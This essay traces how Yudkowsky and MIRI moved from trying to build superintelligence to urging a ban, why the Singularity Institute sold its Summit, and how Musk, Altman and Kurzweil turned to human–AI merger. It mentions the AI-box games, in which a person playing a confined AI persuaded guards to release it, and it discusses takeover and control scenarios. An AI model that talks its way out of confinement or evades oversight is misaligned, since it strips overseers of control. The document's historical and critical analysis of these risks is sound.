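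In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed an institution to carry this out, and in the announcement he gave 2010 as the target date. He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. The founders intended to build a superintelligence themselves rather than warn others against it. The institute's declared purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which uses the organization's later name.

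### The inference he abandoned

Yudkowsky gave up his old view in stages. In the April 2001 revision of the *Principles*, he wrote that he had once been sure "that superintelligent meant super-ethical". He still thought this was probably true, but he no longer knew whether such ethics would look like kindness to a human being. He used the term "Shiva-Singularity" for the case where a superintelligence was certain to exterminate humanity, and he thought all of humanity might share even that as a goal. Dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless to him than dying of old age. At this stage he was close to Moravec's successor view.

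In June 2001 Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length study of how engineers could design an AI's goals so that it would be benevolent. He still did not favor Joy's remedy, relinquishment, and put a minus sign beside it in the table of contents and a plus sign beside "selective support". In a later Singularity Institute paper, Muehlhauser and Helm nevertheless cited Joy among those who had warned that a powerful AI with the wrong goals could be disastrous.

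In essays from 2008, Yudkowsky recalled that Friendly AI had begun as a fallback, in case there was no objective morality for a machine to discover. He described himself in those years as fighting a "rearguard action" against the truth, conceding one point after another while finding new reasons for the same plan. Timelines dates his full change of mind, which he called his "naturalistic awakening", to between 2000 and 2003. He then accepted that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

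The mistake is in the fourth step of the 1996 argument. A mind can question a goal only by some standard, and that standard is part of the mind. A machine that wants only paperclips will question its plan for a second factory and drop it if another plan would yield more paperclips. If it asks whether to go on wanting paperclips, it will judge that question too by how many paperclips each answer leads to. It may notice that nobody justified the goal, but it will treat this as a defect only if its builders made it care about justification. Many people do care, and the young Yudkowsky mistook a habit of thoughtful humans for a property of intelligence in general.

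This objection holds even if there are moral truths. A superintelligence could discover them all and ignore them, just as a person can understand the rules of chess without wanting to play. Some philosophers reply that a fully rational being who recognizes a duty must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. They may be right about beings that are rational in their sense. But a program that searches for the actions most likely to produce a given result can be extremely capable without being rational in that sense, so their view gives little assurance that a superintelligence would act morally.

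In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) apologized for still using the word "superintelligence" when "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. An optimization process is anything that reliably steers towards a few outcomes out of many possible ones. Natural selection, for example, produced eyes and wings without reflecting on anything. The new term was clumsy, but it didn't suggest a wise being pondering the meaning of life.

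He now proposed that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes agree. In 1996 he had expected the machine to find the right goal by itself. Now he thought its builders had to direct it to human wishes, and that its intelligence would not correct their mistakes. He had no method for computing such wishes and no guarantee that they would agree. He also didn't expect the theory to last. In May he joked that he planned to have an unexpected insight in late June, and then reported that the insight had taken two days.

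Yudkowsky also returned to Vinge's idea of a confined AI. In two games in 2002 and another in 2005, he played the AI in a text conversation while a volunteer played a guard who could choose whether to release it. All three guards let him out. He lost two later games and kept the conversations secret, so the results are weak evidence of how a real machine would do. But he would have had little reason to test the guards if he still trusted superintelligence to be ethical.

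### Bostrom's two expectations

Nick Bostrom both hoped for superintelligence and feared it from early on, so he didn't go through a conversion like this. In his 1998 paper on when superintelligence would arrive, he expected it to bring better medicines and end boring or dangerous work. He also wrote that people might see it as a threat to the survival of the species. He called it "a contentious topic" whether programmers could guarantee that superintelligence would never harm anyone. If they couldn't, he expected people to build it anyway, for profit, out of curiosity, or because they didn't mind machines gradually displacing humans.

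In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In one of his examples, programmers ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It acts without malice, but it carries out the request by converting all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

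The second half of the definition comes from Bostrom's transhumanism. He thought humanity's potential was so great that surviving forever without developing beyond its present state would be a catastrophe, though most people would call that a success. Under this definition, either giving up superintelligence for good or building it badly could be an existential disaster.

### Is a good outcome the default?

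In 2005, the optimists and those who feared superintelligence still agreed about most of the future. Both groups took seriously the possibility of superintelligence in the coming decades, though Bostrom later put the chance of it arriving by 2033 at under 50%. They thought it could end disease and ageing, and that biology set no lasting limit on what people could become. They disagreed about what would happen if developers made no special effort to make it safe. The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003) quoted Kurzweil as saying that defenses would "grow along with the dangers". Yudkowsky had come to believe that a superintelligence would be safe only if someone first worked out how to give it the right goals.

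Whether it makes sense to hurry depends on whether a good outcome is the default. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky had argued that delay condemns people to death, since about 150,000 die every day. That is 55 million a year, or about 0.9 per cent of the six billion people then alive. If a superintelligence would end death if all went well and kill everyone if it didn't, then, counting only the living, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses when it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.9 percentage points. A year's delay can't meet that test if a good outcome is the default and the risk is already below 0.9 per cent, but it easily could if disaster is the default and the year is spent on successful safety research.

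Counting future generations makes the case for caution far stronger. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and the delay would take up less than 1 per cent of that time. But waiting doesn't lower the risk by itself, and in 2005 only a handful of people were working on how to make a superintelligence safe.

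## Why did the Singularity Institute and Singularity University part ways?

The few people working on safe superintelligence in 2005 needed money and recruits, and looked for both among enthusiasts who worried much less about its dangers. The Singularity Institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area that February. The following winter Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal, matched $100,000 of donations to the institute and then joined its board of advisors, according to Timelines.

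### Seven Summits

The first Singularity Summit, a free event, took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Thiel moderated it with Tyler Emerson, the Institute's executive director. Thiel's hedge fund and Kurzweil's website were among the co-sponsors. The organizers announced the speakers' questions in a press release, which Yudkowsky (2006) posted to a mailing list as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. Kurzweil, the keynote speaker, would ask whether the singularity would arrive gradually or suddenly and how humans would stay in control. Yudkowsky would ask how to shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit. The questions were similar, though the two men expected different answers.

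Accounts differ on who founded the Summit. The Institute later claimed credit, sometimes jointly with Kurzweil and Thiel. Before the first Summit, however, Emerson insisted that it was a Stanford event which the Institute only co-sponsored. His correction appears in Fight Aging!'s 2006 blog post *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*.

A reader named Kip Werking complained under the same post that the Institute was far too confident of a good outcome. Michael Anissimov, its advocacy director, replied that everyone there was "horribly afraid that the Singularity will be a disaster", and Emerson added that optimism about the singularity was foreign to him. Werking then quoted the Institute's website, which described its mission as accelerating the singularity "in order to hasten its human benefits". Emerson answered that some of the site was four or five years out of date. The Institute's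 leaders had therefore broken with the optimists in private before the first Summit, but there was little sign of this on their website.

The Institute's *Singularity Summit* page, published under its later name, MIRI, lists the program for every year. Kurzweil appeared at all seven Summits and Yudkowsky at five.

| Year | Place | Kurzweil | Yudkowsky or a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford | "The Singularity: a hard or soft takeoff?" | "The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion" |
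| 2007 | Bay Area | A dialogue with Yudkowsky and two others | "The Challenge of Friendly AI" |
| 2008 | San Jose | "Exponential progress in information technologies" | Ben Goertzel, on his open-source AI project OpenCog |
| 2009 | New York | "Critics of the singularity" | "Cognitive biases and giant risks" |
| 2010 | San Francisco | "The mind and how to build one" | "Simplified humanism and positive futurism" |
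| 2011 | New York | "From Eliza to Watson to passing the Turing Test" | "Open problems in friendly artificial intelligence" |
| 2012 | Bay Area | "How to Create a Mind" | Luke Muehlhauser, "The Singularity, Promise and Peril" |

Hopeful speakers came from the Institute as well as the University. Goertzel, the Institute's director of research until 2010, called his 2007 talk "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try". The Institute also gave his project a grant, so it was funding work on general AI while warning about it.

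The Summit grew quickly. More than 800 people came in 2009, and a weekend ticket cost $498, according to Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009). But most of the talks had little to do with the Institute's main concern. Of the 24 sessions in 2011, only Yudkowsky's had Friendly AI in its title. Other speakers that year covered regenerative medicine, robot swarms and the history of Bayes' theorem.

Kurzweil was certainly a partner in the Summits, but there is no good evidence that he helped to run the Institute. Joshua Fox, a supporter who first came across the Institute in 2005, wrote in *The Singularity Wars* that Kurzweil served on its board "in varying capacities" up to 2010, but he got the dates from Wikipedia. A commenter who knew the board minutes replied that Emerson and Kurzweil had misunderstood each other, and that for most of this time Kurzweil didn't know he was a director. The commenter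 had joined later and had no first-hand knowledge either.

### Singularity University

Peter Diamandis, who ran the X Prize Foundation and promoted private spaceflight, got the idea for a university from reading *The Singularity Is Near*, according to Scientific American's *Singularity University*. He pitched it to Kurzweil over dinner in 2008. They founded Singularity University with several partners that September, during a conference at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, and announced it in February 2009. It has never been an accredited university.

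NASA leased space to Singularity University, and Google gave it $1 million, according to Digital Trends' *From Google And NASA, Singularity U*. The University at first listed Pete Worden, the director of NASA's Ames Research Center, as a founder. NASA (2009) later updated its announcement to clarify that Worden had hosted the founding conference and offered advice, but that no NASA employee had a role in running the University or a financial interest in it. Barney Pell and Sonia Arrison, two of the dozen or so "associate founders" who gave money and time, also spoke at Singularity Summits.

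The main summer course lasted nine weeks and cost $25,000 in 2009. Students spent the first three weeks studying ten fields, including AI, nanotechnology, energy, finance, and law and ethics, and the next three studying one of those fields. Executives could take a shorter course. The ten-day version cost $15,000 by 2013, according to Wikipedia's *Singularity University*. That was nearly four times the summer course's 2009 price per day.

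The University taught that "exponentially advancing technologies" would let its graduates solve "humanity's grand challenges", such as disease, poverty and climate change. In the launch announcement, SpaceRef's *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus* (2009), Kurzweil said only these technologies had the scale to solve them. Diamandis offered executives a "forward-looking radar" for the next five to ten years of their industries. The Daily Beast's *Singularity University* describes him telling one executive class that self-driving cars would end all driving deaths within a decade, and that AI would help make excellent medical care essentially free.

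This advice applies the law of accelerating returns to business, but it stops well short of the singularity, since a chief executive planning ten years ahead in 2009 had no need to think about the 2040s. Fox argued that the University had little to do with the singularity "even under Kurzweil's definition", and reported that Yudkowsky called its work "technoyay". One commenter expected the University to dispute Fox's argument, because preparing people for accelerating change is reasonable if one believes such change leads to a singularity.

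The Institute wanted a much smaller audience. In November 2012 it brought four people to Berkeley, including Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, to spend a week on one mathematical problem in Friendly AI. They got a result they thought was worth one to three papers. The Institute aimed to raise $230,000 in its winter fundraiser that year, about what nine students would have paid for the University's summer course at its 2009 price.

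### What each side sold and bought

On 6 December 2012 the University announced that it had bought the Summit. The agreement also gave it the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org, and the Institute would choose a new name and help to produce the Summit in some later years (Singularity University, 2012). Rob Nail, the University's chief executive, said the conference would enrich the University's teaching and expand its network, and that the University was proud to support the Institute's "serious research" on AI.

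Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, said in the same announcement that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000 and that the money would help him hire mathematicians and computer scientists. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), he told supporters that the Institute had spent twelve years mostly building a movement, through the Summit and the discussion site LessWrong. It now had enough supporters to find researchers, he said, if it could afford to pay them. He summed this up as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Neither side gave a price, but most of the proceeds would go into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team.

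On 30 January 2013 the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. It chose a deliberately vague name, explaining that researchers had told it they could feel awkward working for an organization whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". Its mission stayed the same. Singularity.org still sent visitors to MIRI's new site in July, but the University had taken over the address by August.

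### Confusion, money or disagreement?

Both parties gave brand confusion as the reason for the new name, and the confusion was real. Two organizations in the same region used the same unusual word, and Kurzweil had links to both. Fox had heard University graduates say they were "at Singularity last week", using the word as the school's name. This explains why one of them had to change its name, but not why the Institute gave up the conference, which it could have kept after renaming itself.

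Money for research explains the sale of the conference better. The Institute had just moved its rationality training into a separate organization, the Center for Applied Rationality, so the Summit was the second large activity it gave up within months. It was also under outside pressure to improve. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a group that evaluates charities, had published his reasons for not recommending the Institute to donors. Without knowing the price, though, outsiders can't tell whether the payment was large enough to be a motive or was only a welcome extra.

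The two organizations also differed over risk, which made the sale sensible. In the newsletter announcing it, the Institute described advanced AI as a threat to human survival that could displace civilization merely by using up the resources people need. The University planned to make AI and robotics one track of the new Summit, alongside energy, medicine and entrepreneurship. Such a conference had little value for an organization that now wanted to do mathematics. Fox thought the Summit had always been "off-topic" for the Institute. A commenter on his essay was delighted by the sale and had found it bizarre to give "stage time" to people who disagreed with the Institute.

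None of this amounts to a schism. Press releases usually leave out quarrels, so the friendly tone of the announcements is weak evidence of good relations. Fox is a better witness, since he was close to the Institute but had often criticized how it was run. He wrote that he had heard no squabbling over the name, "just confusion from those who were not in the know". He joked that the outcome vindicated Ronald Coase, the economist who argued that if people can bargain easily, property will go to whoever values it most. The timing also counts against a sudden break, since Emerson had already rejected optimism in 2006 and the two sides then put on seven Summits together.

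When the Institute gave up the Summits, it lost a mixed program that put people worried about AI in front of the scientists and investors they most needed to reach, which a workshop for four mathematicians could not do. According to Timelines, the Summits had played an important part in interesting the physicist Max Tegmark in AI risk, which led to the founding of the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, both spoke at the 2010 Summit. The University did not continue the Summit in its old form. EA Global, a conference series for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, took on some of its character, and a former Summit producer organized it in some years.

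### The University after the sale

In 2013 Singularity University changed from a nonprofit to a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared public purpose. In February 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published an investigation that included allegations of sexual harassment and discrimination and reported that Google had stopped paying for the summer program. In *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article*, Nail (2018) replied that many of the accusations concerned a "predecessor organization". He had run the nonprofit since October 2011, so this distanced him from the accusations less than it seemed to. He also wrote that the University had decided to postpone and redesign the program months before Google cut its funding, and that 14 people had lost their jobs because of the postponement.

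The company raised $32 million from investors that year, but the recovery was short. Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits* reports that Nail left in November 2019 while the company was planning further job cuts. Early in 2021, Covid-19 spread among guests at a mostly maskless conference that Diamandis led in California.

The University has kept its message. In August 2025 it announced online courses, beginning with an "Exponential Primer" taught by Diamandis (Singularity University, 2025). In 2026 it still tells business leaders on its website that the next hundred years will bring 20,000 years of technological change, and supports the claim with the words "Ray Kurzweil did the math". Kurzweil remains chancellor and a board member, according to Singularity University's *Ray Kurzweil*.

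### From building superintelligence to banning it

MIRI changed far more. After the sale, it spent years on the mathematics of Friendly AI, much of it unpublished after 2018. At the end of 2020 it reported that its newer lines of research were going slowly and it needed to change course. In January 2024 it announced that its priorities were now policy and public communication. In a discussion of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), a commenter familiar with the organization described its main focus as finding "ways to make it likelier that a halt occurs". Its leaders no longer had enough hope in their mathematical program to keep funding it, though they still sponsored some alignment research.

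Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the argument to the public in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two months later MIRI published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes that governments halt dangerous advances while people keep the AI applications that are already safe. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, the agreement would do this mainly by limiting how much computation developers may use to train a model, and would also restrict some kinds of research. In May 2026 MIRI wrote that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". *Announcing* (MIRI, 2026) reports that MIRI had published an article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, urging the US government to lead a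 worldwide halt.

MIRI had set out to build a superintelligence itself, and Yudkowsky had opposed Joy's call for relinquishment. MIRI now wants governments to impose a narrower version of relinquishment, limited to one technology. To meet Vinge's objection that a ban only lets someone else get there first, it wants the ban to bind rivals too. In October 2026 MIRI updated a memo that collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures in favor of international cooperation on AI. These statements show a willingness to talk but fall well short of an agreement to stop development.

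## Why did technology leaders return to the idea of merging after 2016?

MIRI responded to the danger of superintelligence by asking governments to stop its development. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who helped found OpenAI in December 2015, shared much of MIRI's fear but didn't believe anyone would stop, so they turned to merger instead. Kurzweil had presented merger mainly as the next step in evolution, which people would want for its own sake. Musk and Altman also wanted it as a defense against being surpassed. Vinge and More had made similar defensive arguments years earlier, but Musk and Altman could pay for the research.

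### Musk and the house cat

At a technology conference in California in June 2016, Musk said that people would need "neural laces" in their brains to keep up with AI, according to Reuters' *Tech CEOs Declare This the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A neural lace is a mesh of electronics that connects the brain to a computer wirelessly. Musk expected that even a benevolent AI would treat people as pets. He said, "I don't love the idea of being a house cat," and suggested adding a layer of AI to the brain (Business Insider's *Elon Musk thinks we need to add a layer of digital intelligence*). He also said that if nobody else built the lace, he probably should (BioEdge's *Unless we act quickly, humans will be house pets to robots*). He founded Neuralink that year with eight scientists and engineers, after meeting more than 1,000 candidates, according to Contrary Research.

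In Dubai the following February, Musk said a fast brain interface could solve both the "control problem and the usefulness problem", according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk is convinced we need to become machines* (2017). The control problem is how to stop a superintelligence from acting against people. The usefulness problem is what purpose people serve once machines do everything better. Solving only the control problem could leave people safe but useless, like house cats.

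Musk gave his fullest explanation to the blogger Tim Urban for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, a very long article from 2017. His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. People will build AI that far exceeds human intelligence. Musk had told Urban in 2015 that "we shouldn't build it", but two years later he thought his warnings had achieved nothing.
2. A small group might then monopolize the AI, or the AI might go rogue.
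3. To prevent a monopoly, as many people as possible should have AI. Urban gives this as Musk's reason for starting OpenAI.
4. To prevent a rogue AI, people should make AI part of themselves. The more separate it is, Musk said, "the more likely it is to turn on us".
5. How closely people and AI can join depends on the speed of the connection, so somebody has to build a faster one.

He chose implants over genetics because a child takes twenty years to grow up. He wanted "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" to decide the future together.

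The fourth step assumes that closeness brings agreement, which niplav disputed. Separately, having billions of symbiotes might not keep people safe if attack were easier than defense. Musk compared AI to Superman's powers, which would be fine if everybody came from Krypton, but not if there were only one Superman and he had Hitler's character. Urban took this to mean that enhanced people would keep each other in check. But if one in a million of 8 billion enhanced people wanted to kill as many others as possible, the rest would have to stop all 8,000 of them every time. Bill Joy had earlier raised the same worry about engineered germs.

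Musk claimed only that merger would help. When Urban objected that an enhanced brain would still be far slower than a computer, Musk agreed that a faster link wouldn't solve everything, but called it "directionally correct" and asked why anyone would go in another direction. MIRI would answer that people could stop developing advanced AI, which Musk had also once wanted but had given up on as impossible.

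The plan also depends on timing. Musk told Urban that he didn't want superintelligence to get too far ahead of the interface, and that people without disabilities could use the interface in about 8 to 10 years, which meant between 2025 and 2027. At the end of 2026, Neuralink's implants are still available only to patients in trials. In 2023 Musk founded an AI company, xAI, to compete with OpenAI. His companies are therefore developing the two technologies in the order he warned against. He could say that other companies would have built the AI anyway, but then the plan has to work even if the interface comes late.

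In 2018 Musk compared people's prospects to those of gorillas and chimpanzees, which humans had pushed into small corners of the Earth. Axios' *Elon Musk* also reports that he wanted to "democratize" intelligence so that governments and large corporations would not monopolize digital intelligence. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) calls medical uses a "stepping stone" toward his larger goal.

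By September 2026, Musk was making a milder claim. In an interview with Chinese state television, summarized in 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), he said that anything that speeds up human communication would improve the alignment between people and machines. He put the peak human rate at about 100 bits a second, ten times Zheng and Meister's estimate. A faster channel might well help people explain what they want, but it wouldn't make an AI act on the explanation.

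Neuralink has raised a lot of money on this vision and on its medical results. Peter Thiel's Founders Fund led a $280 million round, according to Reuters' *Musk's Neuralink raises fresh cash at $9 billion valuation, Semafor reports* (2025). Thiel had earlier supported the Singularity Institute. A $650 million round followed in June 2025, and its investors included Thrive Capital, one of OpenAI's largest backers (SiliconANGLE's *Neuralink raises $650M at reported $9B pre-money valuation*, 2025). The company said it was connecting to more neurons and brain regions "to unlock new dimensions of human potential" (pharmaphorum's *Neuralink raises $650m to widen use of brain implants*).

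### Altman before and after OpenAI

In 2015, Altman was as frightened as Musk. In two blog posts, reprinted in *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He didn't expect it to be malicious, but he thought a machine with some other goal might remove people the way people wash bacteria off their hands. He wrote that if evolution replaced humans with something fitter, the system would in a sense be working as designed, but he felt that people should resist being replaced.

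The posts came out of the world that the Singularity Institute had built. Altman recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, mentioned the experiments in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI, and thanked Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's former director, for reading a draft. His remedy was regulation:

- Governments should watch for groups making unusual progress, and companies should regularly show regulators what their systems can do.
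- Past a certain point, developers should work on computers cut off from all networks, and a person should approve each round of self-improvement.
- The first superhuman machine should have rules against harming humanity, and should detect rival machines but do nothing about them.
- Groups that comply should get generous research funding.

The last item on his list was a long-term plan for living with such machines, and "the most optimistic version" of it seemed to be some kind of human–machine merge. He added that nobody had to work this out yet.

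In *The Merge*, two years later, Altman no longer thought merging could wait. He wrote that superhuman AI was going to happen unless people destroyed themselves first, and that scientific progress "probably cannot be stopped". He now called merger "probably our best-case scenario". By then he was helping to build the technology at OpenAI, and he said the most surprising thing he had learned there was how closely AI breakthroughs followed increases in computing power. He still wanted governments to coordinate, but complained that coordination doesn't happen quickly.

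Altman wrote that without a merger, humanity could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Moravec would have accepted that outcome for humanity, since he thought the machines would carry on what mattered about people. Altman also called the machines descendants, but he wanted living people to have a place among them.

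He expected merger to be gradual, and suggested that people had stopped saying "singularity" partly because the word implies a single moment. He thought merger had already begun with phones and social media feeds. It could continue with electrodes in the brain, or people "could all just become really close friends with a chatbot".

This definition is too broad for Altman's argument. If merging includes having a phone or befriending a chatbot, then it has certainly begun, but it protects nobody because it doesn't join people's aims to the machine's. Altman showed that merging in this broad sense was happening, but he recommended it for benefits that only a merger of aims could bring.

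### Kurzweil's version in 2024

Kurzweil, meanwhile, hardly changed his argument. *The Singularity Is Nearer*, subtitled "When We Merge with AI", keeps his 2005 book's division of the history of the universe into six epochs. The first four are matter, life, brains and technology. In the fifth, people merge with their technology, and in the sixth, intelligence spreads through the universe. On this account, people who connect their brains to the cloud are continuing a process that began with the first atoms, and they have reason to do so even without an enemy.

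In Kurzweil's evolutionary argument, merger is simply good for people, so they can wait until it is safe. Even if that took thirty years, they would miss only the benefits of merging sooner. Merger could also begin with a few volunteers. In Musk's defensive argument, merger has to be ready before the danger arrives to be of any use, and it has to reach nearly everyone, or at least enough people to protect the rest. Slow progress in brain interfaces therefore weakens Musk's argument much more than Kurzweil's.

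In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman returned to the word "singularity", which he had earlier said people were avoiding. He wrote that "the takeoff has started", though daily life had so far changed less than one might expect. Merger now had a small part in his vision, whereas in 2017 he had wanted everybody on one team. He imagined true high-bandwidth brain interfaces as one of many possible inventions of the 2030s, and thought that some people would probably choose to "plug in" while many others lived much as before.

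### Merge Labs and Subsense

Merge Labs, a company named after the idea of merging, launched publicly on 15 January 2026. It had raised $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video game executive Gabe Newell and others, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. Gülen (2026) reports in *OpenAI secures largest stake in $250 million Merge Labs seed round* that OpenAI invested the most, and TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman* gives a valuation of about $850 million.

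Altman is one of six co-founders. Two of the others, Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, had worked with him on World, a project to verify people's identities. Mikhail Shapiro, a Caltech engineer, studies ways to image and control cells deep in the body. Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman had built ultrasound devices at Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit. Core Memory's reporter had introduced Altman to Norman in about September 2024.

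Merge Labs hopes to read brain activity with ultrasound, which can penetrate centimeters of tissue, compared with millimeters for electrodes. Norman said it could resolve details of about 100 microns. A cube of mouse cortex that wide holds around 200 cells, so ultrasound alone could not distinguish individual cells. The company therefore wants to put proteins into neurons that change the ultrasound signal when a cell is active. Core Memory assumes this would require gene therapy, and notes that no existing therapy spreads widely enough through the brain and that a dose for one adult could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Shapiro wants "as many people as possible" to use the product. Blania expects the work to take many years.

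In 2017 Altman recommended merger to avert a conflict between species, but OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) mentions no such conflict. It presents brain interfaces as the next improvement in computing, a "natural, human-centered way for anyone to seamlessly interact with AI". OpenAI will also help with AI models for the research. Merge Labs' own text, copied in Live Forever Club's *Merge Labs*, lists restoring lost abilities, supporting healthier brain states, bringing people closer together and expanding what they can create "alongside advanced AI", a phrase that still treats AI as separate from people. Blania came closer to Altman's 2017 argument when he told Core Memory that such a device was as important as human-level AI, but his reason was that it would make AI meaningful to people.

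Altman still fears AI. In a September 2026 interview, quoted by Fortune, he said he got nervous when he heard that people thought they had sufficiently solved alignment. But he no longer publicly offers merger as the main answer. On 1 May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools "to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them".

Kurzweil joined the business too, as product and vision advisor to the start-up Subsense, which announced his role on 2 September 2026. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes the company's plan to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with magnetic coils in a cap. The particles would stimulate neurons or help read their activity. They are much simpler than Kurzweil's nanobots, which would carry their own computers. Subsense has raised $27 million and is experimenting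 on mice, but the cap it showed its guests didn't work. Kurzweil told them that the aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain. Like Musk, he now argues that a separate device slows people's access to AI.

Others are leaving AI companies for the same goal. Naomi Bashkansky resigned from OpenAI in July 2026 to join Conduit, which wants to turn thoughts into text using a headband. In *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) hopes that AI will stop being a coworker whom people "desperately try to keep up with" and become an extension of them. She imagines looking at a chart in 2027 and being confused by its labels, which an AI agent rewrites before she has put the complaint into words. Later, while she is making coffee, a passing thought about a lunch appointment leads the agent to decide that another chart needs updating. She finds this delightful, but the machine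 is choosing the task, which is how the implant in the earlier example came to govern its owner.

### Faster AI, better devices or money?

Each possible cause of the revival would leave different traces.

| Main cause | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI | Interest rises after advances in AI, even if implants haven't improved | Musk cited AlphaGo; Altman cited computing power; Blania cited the approach of human-level AI |
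| New neurotechnology | Interest follows laboratory results, and money spreads across many companies | Merge Labs rests on recent research, but a few companies took most of the money |
| Commercial interest | Companies stress benefits to customers and stop talking about danger | OpenAI's and Neuralink's announcements fit |

Judging by the dates, AI was probably the original cause. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, three months before Musk's remarks about the house cat, and Musk cited the win to Urban as a sign of how fast AI was advancing. Neurotechnology had supplied an idea but not a usable device. Researchers including Harvard's Charles Lieber were already working on an electronic mesh for the brain, as ScienceAlert's *Elon Musk says we're going to need brain implants* explains, but Neuralink later used a different design.

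Altman wrote about merging before OpenAI existed and more than ten years before Merge Labs, so commercial interest can't explain why he first liked the idea. It could explain why he kept it, because a story in which people merge with AI instead of losing to it is obviously useful to the head of an AI company, whether or not he ever sells an implant.

New science mattered more for the second wave of companies. Shapiro said that Merge Labs builds on advances people thought impossible 15 years ago, several made by its own team members. Other investors are backing similar work. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million in October for another ultrasound interface, which uses chips licensed from an existing maker. AI and neurotechnology are hard to separate as causes of the renewed interest in merging, because AI decodes the brain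 signals. The UC Davis speech implant reached 99 per cent accuracy with AI decoding, according to Constantin (2026) in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*.

Investment in neurotechnology is very concentrated. Neurotech Reports' *Funding outlook for neurotech startups moves to extremes* found that brain-interface companies took 76 per cent of the capital over several recent quarters but made only 36 per cent of the deals. Neuralink's $650 million round in 2025 alone was 32 per cent of the total. Adding Merge Labs' $252 million and the $286 million that BrainCo raised outside the United States brings the three companies' share to about 58 per cent (1,188/650 × 32). If new science alone were driving investment, more of the money would probably reach companies without a famous founder. Some does reach them. Bloomberg's *Neuralink Rival Science Raises $230 Million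 for Eye Implant* (2026) describes a company worth $1.5 billion whose first product is for blind people, and its investors don't need to believe in merger.

Setbacks would distinguish the motives better than successes would. If AI progress stalled while implants kept improving, people who wanted a defense should lose interest, while people excited by the science should not. If healthy customers refused to buy, companies in it for the money would return to medicine or close, while anyone who thought survival was at stake would look for other funding. Most directly, leaders who believe that people must merge before superintelligence arrives should be willing to slow AI down when the interface falls behind. This test is already possible because the interface has fallen far behind, and both men's AI companies are still racing to advance AI.

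On this evidence, Musk and Altman took up the idea of merging because AI was advancing quickly, and recent neurotechnology shaped the form Merge Labs has given it. Commercial interest best explains why the threat from AI no longer appears in the announcements.

### Torres on the end of humanity

Émile Torres, who also attacks the successor view, thinks merger would end the human species as it exists now. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) focuses on uploading. In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge was uploading brains to the cloud, and that he would love it. He later signed up with Nectome, a company that hoped to preserve brains for uploading.

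Torres argues that uploaded minds would amount to a new species because they would have no bodies, would never age, and could share memories and personality traits so easily that the boundaries between individuals would blur. Torres also asks who would own the computers and predicts that the billionaires who want to escape into them will never let everyone else in.

The prediction about billionaires is stated too confidently, since companies usually make more money by selling a technology to everybody, as they did with phones. The point about ownership is stronger, because a person who lives on somebody else's server can't leave, and the owner could raise the rent, alter the person or switch the server off.

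The argument about species also does not apply to everything called a merger. A paralyzed man who types with an implant is plainly human, and so is a healthy woman who uses a headband. Torres accuses Altman of contradicting himself by promising tools that augment people, but Altman could answer that augmentation was always the mild form of the merge, and that he wanted the merge so that machines would not replace people.

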